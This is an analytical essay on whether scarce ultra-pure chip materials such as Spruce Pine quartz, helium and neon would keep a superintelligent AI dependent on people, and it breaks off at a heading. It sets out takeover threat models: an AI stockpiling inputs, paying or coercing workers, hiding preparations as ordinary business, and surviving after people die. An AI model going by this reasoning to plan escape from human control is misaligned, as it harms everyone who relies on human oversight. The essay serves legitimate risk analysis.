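# Whether Scarce Ultra-Pure Materials Would Meaningfully Delay a Superintelligent AI

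## Which materials chips depend on, and what AI independence means

Modern AI runs on computer chips, and making advanced chips requires extremely pure materials. Several of these materials come from only a few places. Most of the quartz for one essential step comes from a single district in North Carolina, and most of the world's helium comes from a few gas fields. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (2025) found that critical inputs across the industry are clustered in specific regions.

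Some people conclude from this that even a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work) would depend on human industry for many years. They argue that it would still need chips, and that chips need these materials, which people dig, refine and ship. Others reply that it could switch to other materials or other deposits, purify less pure ones, or get by on a small stock. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how chips are made and what it would mean for an AI not to need people.

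### From sand to wafer

The starting material for chips is common. Silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, after oxygen, and most sand is largely silica, a compound of the two. Producers heat silica with carbon to remove the oxygen, leaving a metal-like silicon that is about 98% pure, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of American chipmakers. This silicon is far too impure for chips, and steelmakers use most of it.

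Producers purify silicon while it is part of a liquid compound. Wacker, one of the two largest producers, describes the steps in *Polysilicon*. Hydrogen chloride reacts with the crude silicon to form trichlorosilane (Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂), and distillation separates this liquid from the compounds of other elements. The producer then heats the purified trichlorosilane to about 1,000 °C and passes it over thin, hot silicon rods, where it breaks down and deposits solid silicon (4 SiHCl₃ → Si + 3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂). By that equation, only one silicon atom in four ends up on the rod. The product of this "Siemens process" is polysilicon, which is extremely pure but consists of many small, jumbled crystals.

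Chips use very little polysilicon. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that chipmakers would need 33,500 tonnes in 2025, while solar panel makers would need nearly 1.4 million tonnes of a less pure grade. Five firms make most of the chip grade. Chinese producers dominate the solar grade, but the association says they lack the equipment and know-how to make the chip grade at scale.

Chipmakers need the silicon as one unbroken crystal, and most of them get it by the Czochralski process. A crystal grower loads chunks of polysilicon into a quartz crucible inside an evacuated chamber and melts them at over 1,400 °C. The grower also adds a small, measured amount of a dopant, such as boron or phosphorus, to set how the silicon will conduct electricity. The grower then dips a small seed crystal into the melt and draws it slowly upward while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and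 copies its arrangement of atoms. An ingot for 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips, is about two metres long and weighs about 270 kilograms.

Quartz is used at this stage to make the crucible that holds the melt. The American Ceramic Society explains that at these temperatures, impurities in a lower-grade crucible would leach into the melt and undo the earlier purification. Crucible makers therefore use high-purity quartz, which is natural quartz refined to very low impurity levels. Each crucible is used only once, so ingot production consumes quartz continuously even though none of it is meant to end up in the chip.

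The wafer maker slices the ingot into thin discs, called wafers, with diamond saws, then grinds, etches, polishes and cleans them until they are mirror-smooth. The wafers go to the fab, the factory that makes chips on them.

### Inside the fab

A fab builds circuits in layers, repeating much the same steps for each one. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, and shine light onto the resist through a patterned plate. They then wash part of the resist away and etch the film it no longer covers. Suppliers tune each resist formula to one wavelength of light and one set of etching chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant* reports that every new generation of chips takes hundreds of test cycles between the resist supplier and the chipmaker.

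Many chip layers still rely on deep-ultraviolet lasers, which run on a gas mixture that is about 96 to 97.5% neon, according to SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023). The neon acts as a carrier for the small quantities of other gases that produce the light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses a different light source and machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

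Fabs use most of their fluorine for etching. They turn fluorine-bearing gases into a plasma, an electrically charged gas that removes the exposed film, and use similar gases to clean the chambers in which films grow. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Fluorochemicals Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) covers both uses. Fabs also etch silicon wafers with liquid hydrofluoric acid.

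The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) told the US Geological Survey that fabs run helium behind the wafer to keep the temperature even, use it to carry other gases, and feed it into vacuum chambers and lithography machines. Helium suits these uses because it is chemically inert and conducts heat very well.

Of these materials, silicon is the one that obviously ends up in the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing* contrasts it with helium, which is used in manufacturing but never becomes part of the chip. The same is true of neon, the crucible and the photoresist. A fab must keep buying them, but a finished chip will run for years without any more of them, which matters a good deal for an AI that already has chips.

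### Purity, and what a trace of metal does

Suppliers state purity either in "nines" or as impurities in parts per million, billion or trillion. Chip-grade polysilicon has to be at least 99.999999999% pure, or eleven nines. That leaves at most 0.000000001% impurities, which is one part in 100 billion. This equals 0.01 parts per billion, or 10 parts per trillion.

Other inputs have looser limits. Hydrofluoric acid for electronics may contain up to 10 parts per billion of metals and other positive-ion impurities, about 10 micrograms per litre, according to Hackaday's *Big Chemistry Hydrofluoric Acid* (2024). The best natural quartz reaches five nines, or 10 parts per million of impurities, so a crucible made from it can have a million times the impurity concentration of the silicon inside. Growers can tolerate this partly because crystal growth also purifies the silicon. As the silicon freezes,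 impurities tend to stay in the liquid, and the grower discards what remains of it.

Purity limits are strict because a minute quantity of foreign atoms changes how silicon conducts. Manufacturers add dopants to produce this effect, but accidental contamination produces it where it isn't wanted. Metal contaminants also let current leak through parts of the circuit that should block it, and they weaken the gate oxide, the very thin insulating film that separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon beneath.

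Burte and Aderhold (1997), in *The impact of iron, copper, and calcium contamination of silicon surfaces*, deliberately contaminated wafers, built test capacitors on them, and measured how strong an electric field and how much charge the oxide could take before it broke down. All three metals began to affect the results above 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ atoms per square centimetre. A square centimetre of silicon surface has roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms, so the threshold was between one foreign atom per 700,000 silicon surface atoms and one per 70,000. Manufacturers have some protection when contamination control fails. GlobalWafers' *What is gettering and how does MDZ® help?* describes how wafer makers build features into the silicon that make stray metal harmless.

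The number of steps also pushes standards up. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium says each processing step needs a success rate above 99.999%. If a process has 1,000 steps and a single failure ruins the chip, 99% of chips survive at 99.999% per step, but only 37% survive at 99.9%. The consortium gives cost as the reason for its figure, however. A factory with 37% survival still makes working chips, but needs about 2.7 times as many wafers for the same output. Some purity limits are therefore needed only to keep production profitable, not to make chips work, and an AI might not care about profit.

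### Why some inputs have one source

A chokepoint is an input that comes from one or very few sources and whose loss would stop or sharply cut production. Inputs become chokepoints for different reasons, and those reasons strongly affect how hard a replacement would be to find.

Helium is scarce as a material. It builds up underground over geological time, and companies recover it from the few gas fields where enough has collected. By the figures of Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, the world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, and the United States and Qatar together accounted for three quarters of that. No chemical process turns anything else into helium. A user who loses a supplier can look for another field, recycle, or use less. (When war in the Middle East cut off about a third of world supply in 2026, chipmakers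 kept producing, as Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, reported.)

Quartz is everywhere, but deposits clean enough for crucibles are unusual. The rock at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, melted deep underground with almost no water present, which kept out many of the usual impurities, and then took about 100 million years to cool. According to the American Ceramic Society, the district supplies 70 to 90% of the world's crucible quartz. A hurricane shut down both of its producers in September 2024, but Goodin reported that they were shipping again in October. Whether a deposit is clean enough depends on how much refining someone is willing to pay for, so the limit on quartz is softer than the one on helium.

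Other inputs come mostly from one supplier only because it is the cheapest. One example is gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips and lasers. China made 99% of the world's raw gallium in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, another of the Geological Survey's summaries. Yet gallium occurs at about 50 parts per million in bauxite, the ordinary ore of aluminium, and Schnebele puts the total in the world's bauxite at over a million tonnes. Production in 2025 was about 900 tonnes. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all used to make raw gallium but stopped between 2013 and 2016. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the closure of most other producers to Chinese subsidies. The rest of the world lacks working plants but knows how to build them.

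Some inputs do not fit neatly into one category. Neon makes up 0.0018% of the air, so no country can own the source, but only very large air-separation plants, mostly beside steelworks, collect enough of it to sell. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022) traced Ukraine's share of about half the world's neon to the remains of the Soviet steel industry. Neon's case looks like gallium's, but with some real scarcity. Photoresist production depends on skill. Japanese firms make about 95% of the high-end resists for EUV lithography, according to press reports that TrendForce collected, and rivals lack their decades of accumulated formulas and trials. An AI with great scientific ability might close a gap in skill faster than people could, but it could not increase the amount of helium in a gas field.

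### What it would mean for an AI not to need people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called a completely self-sufficient AI population, which she finds more useful than the vague term "artificial general intelligence". The population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. In a self-sufficient population, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

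Self-sufficiency depends on equipment as much as ability. An AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient if people still do all the physical work there. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient, but they agree that weaker forms of independence could come earlier. Lee can imagine an AI making all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes people would refuse.

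That arrangement shows why taking control is a separate goal from doing without people. A takeover means that an AI, or a group of them, gains lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive or keep working. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly do this while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Scarce materials would then hardly get in the way, because the chips the AI needs already exist and miners in North Carolina could keep mining under the AI's control. Quartz would matter only if the struggle wrecked the supply or people managed to withhold it.

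Doing without people is harder. The AI has to keep its machines going after human labour stops, and Cotra stresses how much constant repair and replacement that would take, starting with the power supply. Chips eventually fail too, but the AI needs new ones only as fast as the old ones wear out. If materials were short, it would have until too few chips were left to find some way of making more. Cotra writes that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, since otherwise they would bring themselves down too. This condition is slightly too strict, because an AI with enough working hardware to last until it could build its own supply chain would also survive, even if it could not yet make wafers when the last person died.

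Growth puts the most strain on material supplies. Cotra's definition requires AIs to grow as well as survive, and a shortage might prevent growth without threatening survival. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, and Cotra's sketch of how they would get it starts with robots digging up semiconductor-grade quartz. Each extra wafer takes more crucible quartz, gas and resist. If the number of chips doubles every year, a stock that would have covered decades of replacements can run out in a few years. Cotra does not expect growth to stop there, though. She thinks that AIs would have to keep finding new raw materials as the old ones ran out, and that they might end up running on microscopic machines made of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Scarce quartz would limit their growth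 only while they made chips roughly the way people do now.

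## The argument from scarce materials, and how to measure the delay

The argument that scarce materials would keep an AI dependent on people for many years requires five premises about some ultra-pure input. An ultra-pure input is a chipmaking material whose impurities must stay at parts per million, parts per billion or less.

1. The AI would lose the supplies of this material that people provide.
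2. Its stocks would not last.
3. No other material or process would do the job.
4. The AI could not open another source or purification route for years.
5. Greater intelligence could not much shorten the physical work.

If all five are true, the AI faces a long delay before it can do without people, however clever it is.

The argument is hard to dismiss because chipmaking needs all of its inputs at once. An AI that has replaced nineteen materials out of twenty still can't make chips, so the argument needs only one shortage that the AI can't solve. The premises also rule out large stocks and good substitutes. With a large stock, an AI could keep making chips while it looked for a new source, and with a good substitute, it wouldn't need the source at all.

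However, all five premises have to hold for the same material. Nobody can manufacture helium, and a quartz crucible lasts for only one ingot, but these facts don't show that either material meets all five conditions. If, for illustration, each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true of quartz, the probability that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chances probably aren't independent, since new mines are more likely to be slow if intelligence can't speed up physical work. That would raise the probability above 33%, but not above 80%.

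### Who argues that an AI would depend on people

Two writers make a similar argument, but about the whole supply chain. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (2023; "TAI" stands for transformative AI), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts argued that an AI which killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. Heninger was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had compared losing to a powerful AI to a moment when "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power plants and replace the parts that break. The AI's chips would also wear out, after five to seven years by Heninger's figure. Making new ones takes a supply chain in which each step has only a few key players, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

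Heninger grants that an AI might work out how to do all this by itself. But it couldn't be confident without trying. Capable robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have capable hands and still have to learn these jobs. If the AI practised beforehand, people would have a better chance of catching it, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips than whether it is lying about its goals. It could also try to coerce or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need all the relevant ones, and they live all over the world. An AI might also not care whether it survived, but Heninger thinks such an AI would probably lack long-term goals and so have less reason to seize resources and kill people.

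This supports the premise about lost supplies in the extreme case where everyone dies at once. It also partly supports the premise about intelligence, since even a brilliant AI would have to run physical tests. The other three premises are assumptions. Heninger names no material and assumes that the AI would have to recreate today's supply chain. The five to seven years refer to finished chips, not to how long a stock of quartz or helium would last.

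Readers on the forum LessWrong replied that an AI able to kill everyone in one second would already have made itself independent. They added that it might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or keep some people alive to do the work. The first reply is convincing for a superintelligent AI, but Heninger is still partly right, because preparing takes time and people might notice.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, identifies a similar condition in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team studied how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to operate without human support. It would need the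 last because some communities would survive the initial catastrophe by isolating themselves, and the AI would have to keep operating after society had collapsed. This is a reason to care about self-sufficiency, but it doesn't establish how long an AI would take to achieve it.

*The Silicon Leash*, an online essay, claims that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for "at least 10-20 years". One main reason is EUV lithography. ASML, the only maker of the machines, has more than 5,000 suppliers and spent 17 years and over €6 billion developing the technology. The other main reason is unwritten knowledge. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its Korean rival Samsung buy the same EUV machines, yet in 2025 over 90% of TSMC's chips in one advanced generation worked, compared with about half of Samsung's. The essay concludes that an AI that took control by force would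 lose the cooperation of the people who have this knowledge.

These facts don't establish a delay of 10 to 20 years, and the essay never derives that range. An earlier version, *The Cooperative Central Planning Handshake*, gives the same range right after a diagram of the supply chain and describes itself as "speculative but actionable". ASML's 17 years fall inside the range, but that is how long it took to invent EUV machines, not how long it takes to build more from an existing design.

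*The Silicon Leash* discusses materials in only a few lines. According to the essay, qualifying a new chemical supplier takes two to three years, and building a plant to process rare earths (a group of metals with many industrial uses) takes seven to ten. Both figures describe human companies working at human speed. They come from a passage about whether technology firms could rescue the chip industry from an economic slump, which has little to do with a takeover. The essay also mentions the industry's former reliance on Ukrainian neon, but it notes in a footnote that stockpiles and recycling prevented a shortage when the war cut off the supply.

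The essay gives reasons to think that an AI would lose supplies, and some evidence that new sources are slow to open. It assumes that no substitute would work. Its own neon example counts against its premise about stocks. It also offers little support for its claim that a clever algorithm can't skip the years of development.

A better defence of that last claim is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no current simulation predicts. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and run it again. The engineer estimates that an AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to between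 16.8% and 18.2%, so capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

The engineer calls this estimate "ultimately a guess", and it concerns a much weaker AI that works within the existing industry, with its machines and its need to make a profit. A superintelligent AI might, for example, find a way to print fine patterns without EUV machines, which the engineer admits would upset the estimate.

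### What the claim about materials adds

The broad argument depends heavily on skill. In their debate, Cotra and Lee considered what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AIs on much of the industry's knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. If she is right, the broad argument is much weaker, because a superintelligent AI should be especially good at acquiring knowledge.

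The argument from scarce materials is meant to apply even to an AI that has learned everything TSMC's engineers know and has enough robots to run the fabs. That AI would still need crucibles to melt silicon in, so a shortage of materials could delay it even if it had solved every other problem. The argument is also easier to check, because people can measure stocks, test purity limits, survey deposits and study past shortages, whereas nobody can yet observe how fast a superintelligent AI would learn to run a fab.

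To get this advantage, the defender has to name a material and show that all five premises hold for it. Showing that it comes from one place isn't enough. *Point of Failure*, a 2024 LessWrong post about fragile supply chains rather than AI, warns with some exaggeration that virtually all semiconductor-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine. Such concentration makes it easier for a single event to cut the supply, which supports the first premise. But the defender would still have to show how much quartz is in storage, what else could hold molten silicon, and how long another deposit would take to open.

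### Measuring the delay

One reader of Heninger's post said that a power-seeking AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. The reader complained that the post didn't help answer this because Heninger hadn't imagined being the AI and actually wanting to solve the problem.

For a single material, an answer needs three quantities. Count time from the day human supplies stop, and let:

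- M be the years until a new source or substitute delivers usable material, including qualification, the trial runs that show it doesn't harm chip output;
- O be the years until everything else needed for chipmaking without people is ready, such as power, robots, working machines and the skill to run them;
- C be the years of production that the stock then covers.

Production can't begin before O. It then runs on the stock until O + C, and the new material arrives at M. The gap in production is therefore:

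gap = max(0, M − O − C)

The "max" picks the larger of the two values, so that the gap is zero when the new material arrives before the stock runs out. Here is how it works for a material that takes six years to replace:

| M | O | C | What happens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Production starts after 4 years, stops after 5 and resumes after 6 | 1 year |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Production starts after 4 years, and the stock lasts until the new material arrives | None |
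| 6 | 0 | 1 | Production starts at once, stops after 1 year and resumes after 6 | 5 years |

In all three cases, the AI can't make chips without the material or a replacement. But with four years of other work to do and two years of stock, the AI loses no time by lacking a source. The material causes a delay only if it is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest date the whole project can finish, and it is on that path only if M is greater than O + C. Showing that chipmakers can't do without a material, or even that a new mine would take six years, is therefore not enough to establish a delay.

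For simplicity, the formula assumes that the AI starts work on the material and on everything else on the same day, and that it leaves the stock alone until the fabs are ready. If the AI had to finish its robots before it could dig a mine, M would be longer. The gap measures lost output, and production need not stop completely. With one year of stock and two years to wait, the AI could run its fabs at half speed for both years and make as many chips as it would by running them at full speed for one year and then stopping.

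If the AI can work on replacing several scarce materials at once, the total delay is the longest gap for any one material, not the sum of the gaps. Suppose again that O is 4. Quartz takes 6 years to replace and the stock covers 1, so the gap is one year. A gas takes 10 years to replace and the stock covers 2, so the gap is four years. The AI makes chips for a year, waits a year for quartz, makes chips for another year with the remaining gas, and then waits three years for more gas. It loses four years in total, the same as it would from the gas shortage alone. A long list of scarce materials is therefore no worse for the AI than the worst material on it, though a longer list is more likely to include a very bad one.

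The formula also shows that the broad argument conflicts with the narrow one. The harder the rest of chipmaking is, the larger O is, and the smaller the gap that materials can cause. On the figures in *The Silicon Leash*, if lithography machines and unwritten knowledge hold the AI up for ten years, a processing plant that takes seven to ten years will be ready by the time the AI needs it, even if the AI has no stock. The same is true of Lee's figure of decades. Someone who accepts either view should expect the AI to depend on people for a long time, but has little reason to think that quartz would be the cause.

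Materials matter most when the AI takes over fabs that already run without people, so that O is close to zero. Such an AI may well have had years in which it could stockpile materials or arrange a second source. But it might also have got the fabs by luck, if people automated them for profit while miners and refiners still did much of their work by hand. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, suggested that companies may have less incentive to automate many upstream parts of the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of those jobs anyway. If the robots arrive late, an AI could have working fabs without the materials to run them.

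### When a delay would matter

A gap in production matters only if it gives people time to notice and respond, changes what the AI has reason to do, or slows the AI's expansion.

A delay is useful only if it comes while people can still respond, so a five-year gap that begins after everyone is dead doesn't help. The most useful delay comes before the AI acts, because it must first build things that people can see. The Samsung engineer expects fab construction and equipment orders to give years of warning. Preparations for a shortage of materials would probably give less warning, because a new quartz mine or a large helium order looks like the ordinary business that such projects usually are when demand for chips is high.

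If the AI takes control but leaves people alive, their strikes or sabotage could still hurt it during any delay before it becomes self-sufficient. The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that they would fight back. Its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do. This is a serious objection to treating any delay before self-sufficiency as protection. But time did matter in the Dutch case, because other countries were still fighting and the Netherlands was free again five years later.

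A delay might also give the AI a reason not to act. *The Cooperative Central Planning Handshake* claims that cooperation is the better choice for any rational AI that plans more than five years ahead, since a conflict could wreck the fabs and the power grid. But it assumes the costs and benefits behind this result instead of estimating them. An AI that cares about the next million years would lose almost nothing by going five years without new chips. It should worry instead about dying out, and a pause in chip production creates that danger only if too many of its existing chips fail before production resumes.

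Even then, the sensible course would be to wait and prepare. A patient AI loses very little by waiting, so a modest risk of dying out could be enough to make it hold off, though it would have no reason to once it had a stock or a second source. The delay would give people time without making the AI any friendlier. Even complete dependence on people wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't think ahead. One of Heninger's readers imagined a fairly weak system that acts out the part of an evil AI, brings society down, and only later finds that nobody is left to maintain it.

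The faster the AI would otherwise have grown, the more a gap sets it back. If the number of chips would have doubled every year, a one-year gap leaves the AI with half as many at any later date than it would otherwise have had, and a five-year gap leaves it with one thirty-second. At 14% a year, the Samsung engineer's baseline for advanced chips, a one-year gap leaves it with only about 12% fewer. Any of these losses could be decisive if the AI had a rival or if people could still resist, but would hardly matter otherwise. The AI might also make up for some of the loss in software, since, as the engineer points out, better algorithms could make it more capable on the chips it already has.

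## Whether an AI would lose the supplies that people provide

The argument from scarce materials starts from the premise that an AI would lose the ultra-pure inputs that people now dig, refine and ship. That depends on what happens to those people. They might all die or stop work at once. They might keep working for an AI that pays them, forces them, or hides that it is the customer. Or machines might take over most of their jobs before any AI seizes control. The premise is clearly true only if people stop work at once, and even then it supports the argument less than one might expect.

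### If people suddenly stop work

If everyone died tomorrow, shipments of quartz from Spruce Pine and helium from Qatar would stop. Every scarce material would run short, but so would countless ordinary supplies. In a debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Without them, the power would probably fail long before the fabs ran out of quartz.

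Scarce materials would be the main obstacle only if power stations and fabs already ran without people but mines and refineries didn't. That could happen during a period Cotra expects, in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure how hard the few remaining people would be to replace. Those people might work mainly in mining and refining.

Even so, the quartz would still be in the ground at Spruce Pine, next to the pits and refineries that people had built. The AI would only have to replace the workers, and robots that could already service a fab could probably learn to dig and clean rock. The two producers there were shipping again the month after the 2024 hurricane, though they had experienced staff. The delay might therefore be months rather than years. It would be longer if the catastrophe also wrecked the refineries, or if survivors refused to give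 up the site.

### If people keep working

An AI with enough money or power could keep human miners working. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that superintelligent AIs would begin by using the human economy. He said they would pay millions of people to build and staff factories, and would coach unskilled workers through each step by watching through their phones. Cotra similarly told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AIs that beat every human expert at computer-based work could use human labour to build robots for themselves, whether or not they had already taken over. She thinks those robots might be able to do everything needed to make more AIs, including gathering the raw materials, within a year or a couple of years.

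The AI loses no supplies as long as people work for pay. Most of the workers wouldn't have to know they were supplying an AI, because a quartz refiner sells to crucible makers, who sell to crystal growers, and none of them has to ask who will own the chips.

Coercion is less dependable, because workers who know what is happening can strike, sabotage machines or run away. How much this matters depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra asked Lee whether thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. She was thinking of today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee was sure that thousands would be too few, but couldn't say whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions. Lee argued that even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine to do the other 1%, and that the same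 is true of repairing cables up telephone poles and in crawl spaces.

The number of people an AI needs matters to Cotra because she studies takeover. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could rely on coerced workers or willing defectors. An AI that depended on tens of millions would have to keep much of human society running to feed, house and transport them.

Lee's objection is weaker for chip materials than for a modern economy as a whole. An AI that only needs chips can do without most of what people make. Chokepoint materials also come from few places by definition, so the workers at a site like the North Carolina district needn't be spread across the globe. But each site depends on suppliers elsewhere. A quartz refinery, for example, needs chemicals, spare parts and power. Lee is therefore probably right that thousands of people would be too few with anything like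 today's robots. With robots that could handle nearly all repairs, the number needed could be much lower.

### If machines already do the work

Forecasts for full automation differ widely. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

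Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early success suggested. Six years before the debate, Lee went to see Starship's delivery robots, which already worked well on a university campus, but they still aren't everywhere. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If so, better AI would quickly make them useful. She also thinks AIs might skip ordinary robots and go straight to microscopic machines, which Lee thinks could take decades. Lee grants that the people-with-earpieces arrangement could be possible ten years or more before robots can do everything.

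They do agree that the number of humanoid robots is worth watching. Lee said that a rapid rise, even in mediocre robots, would be a sign that Lee's view was wrong. The number is rising fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, a trend that implies about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in those months, 432% more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory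 push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Even the lowest of these counts exceeds Epoch's estimate for all of 2025.

These figures support Cotra less than they seem to. Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Fast growth is also easier from a small base. The supply of parts would also limit growth. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Current world output of reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

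Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They thought makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If makers built 3 million in the first year and doubled output every year, they would build 93 million in five years. At a constant 10 million a year, 100 million would take ten years, which is the low end of Lee's range. Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary managers and engineers would run the expansion, and did not account for robots building other robots. A superintelligent AI would probably run the expansion better and use robots to build more robots.

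Chipmakers want fabs that need no staff. Intel, which has been automating its fabs for decades, now plans to have AI agents prepare decisions and assign jobs to robots, though Christa (2026), in *Wie Intel seine Chipfabriken auf KI-Agenten vorbereitet*, warns of snags on the way to an autonomous factory. Samsung (2026) intends to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reported that Samsung has also formed a team to put robots into its fabs, probably starting with routine equipment maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reported that Samsung and its rival memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Micron are working on common charging standards for fab robots. Because even these standards are unsettled, fabs without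 people are probably some years off.

All these projects concern factories and their equipment, not quartz mines or gas fields, so automation could reach the fabs well before it reaches the mines. Cotra doubts such a gap would last, because she expects AI companies to take over the slow parts of their supply chain and automate them. She is sceptical that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AIs are capable enough, but she gives no figures for mining.

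### The industrial explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI and robots could produce an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth. Until now, extra machines have needed extra people to work with them, so a lack of labour eventually limited output. If AI and robots could replace human guidance and manual labour, machines could mine the materials, make the parts and build more factories, power plants and robots, and the new factories would then do the same.

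MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how fast this growth could be with a factory that takes two years to build another like it. If three quarters of the factories are always building more factories, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Robots might pay for themselves faster than that. A $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of a person earning $50,000 would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would earn back its price in less than six months. This holds only while wages don't fall and the robot can do the job. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They also accept that people would have to help build the first good robots, so growth would start gradually.

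MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect material shortages to stop this growth soon. People have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, and it is hard to find a valuable mineral that the world has used up. In their copper example, producing 100 times today's energy from solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of the metal, three times all known and estimated deposits. But the continental crust holds at least 132 trillion tonnes at low concentrations. By their figures, 0.015% of this would be enough, not the 15% they state.

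This is a good argument about elements but a weaker one about ultra-pure inputs. Copper refined from poor ore is still copper, but a crucible made from ordinary quartz may spoil the silicon. None of the elements on their list is scarce in the way helium is. We can't infer from the abundance of silicon how quickly anyone could replace Spruce Pine.

The explosion itself is better evidence that supplies would be secure, because industry can't keep doubling its chip output unless it finds more of every input or learns to use less. If chip output doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and, if nothing else changed, would require 16 times as much crucible quartz. Companies seeking profit would enlarge the existing mines, open others or develop substitutes while people were still in charge. An AI that took over after several doublings would inherit the larger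 supply or the substitutes. If no one could solve the quartz problem, the explosion would stall, and people would learn about the chokepoint long before an AI had to face it alone.

This might not make an AI independent, because the extra quartz might all come from Spruce Pine, leaving supply larger but just as concentrated, or because people might still do the last few jobs at each mine, as Lee expects. Neither problem would cut off an AI that people were still willing to supply. An AI might also take over early in the explosion, before much of this had happened.

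### Whether people would notice

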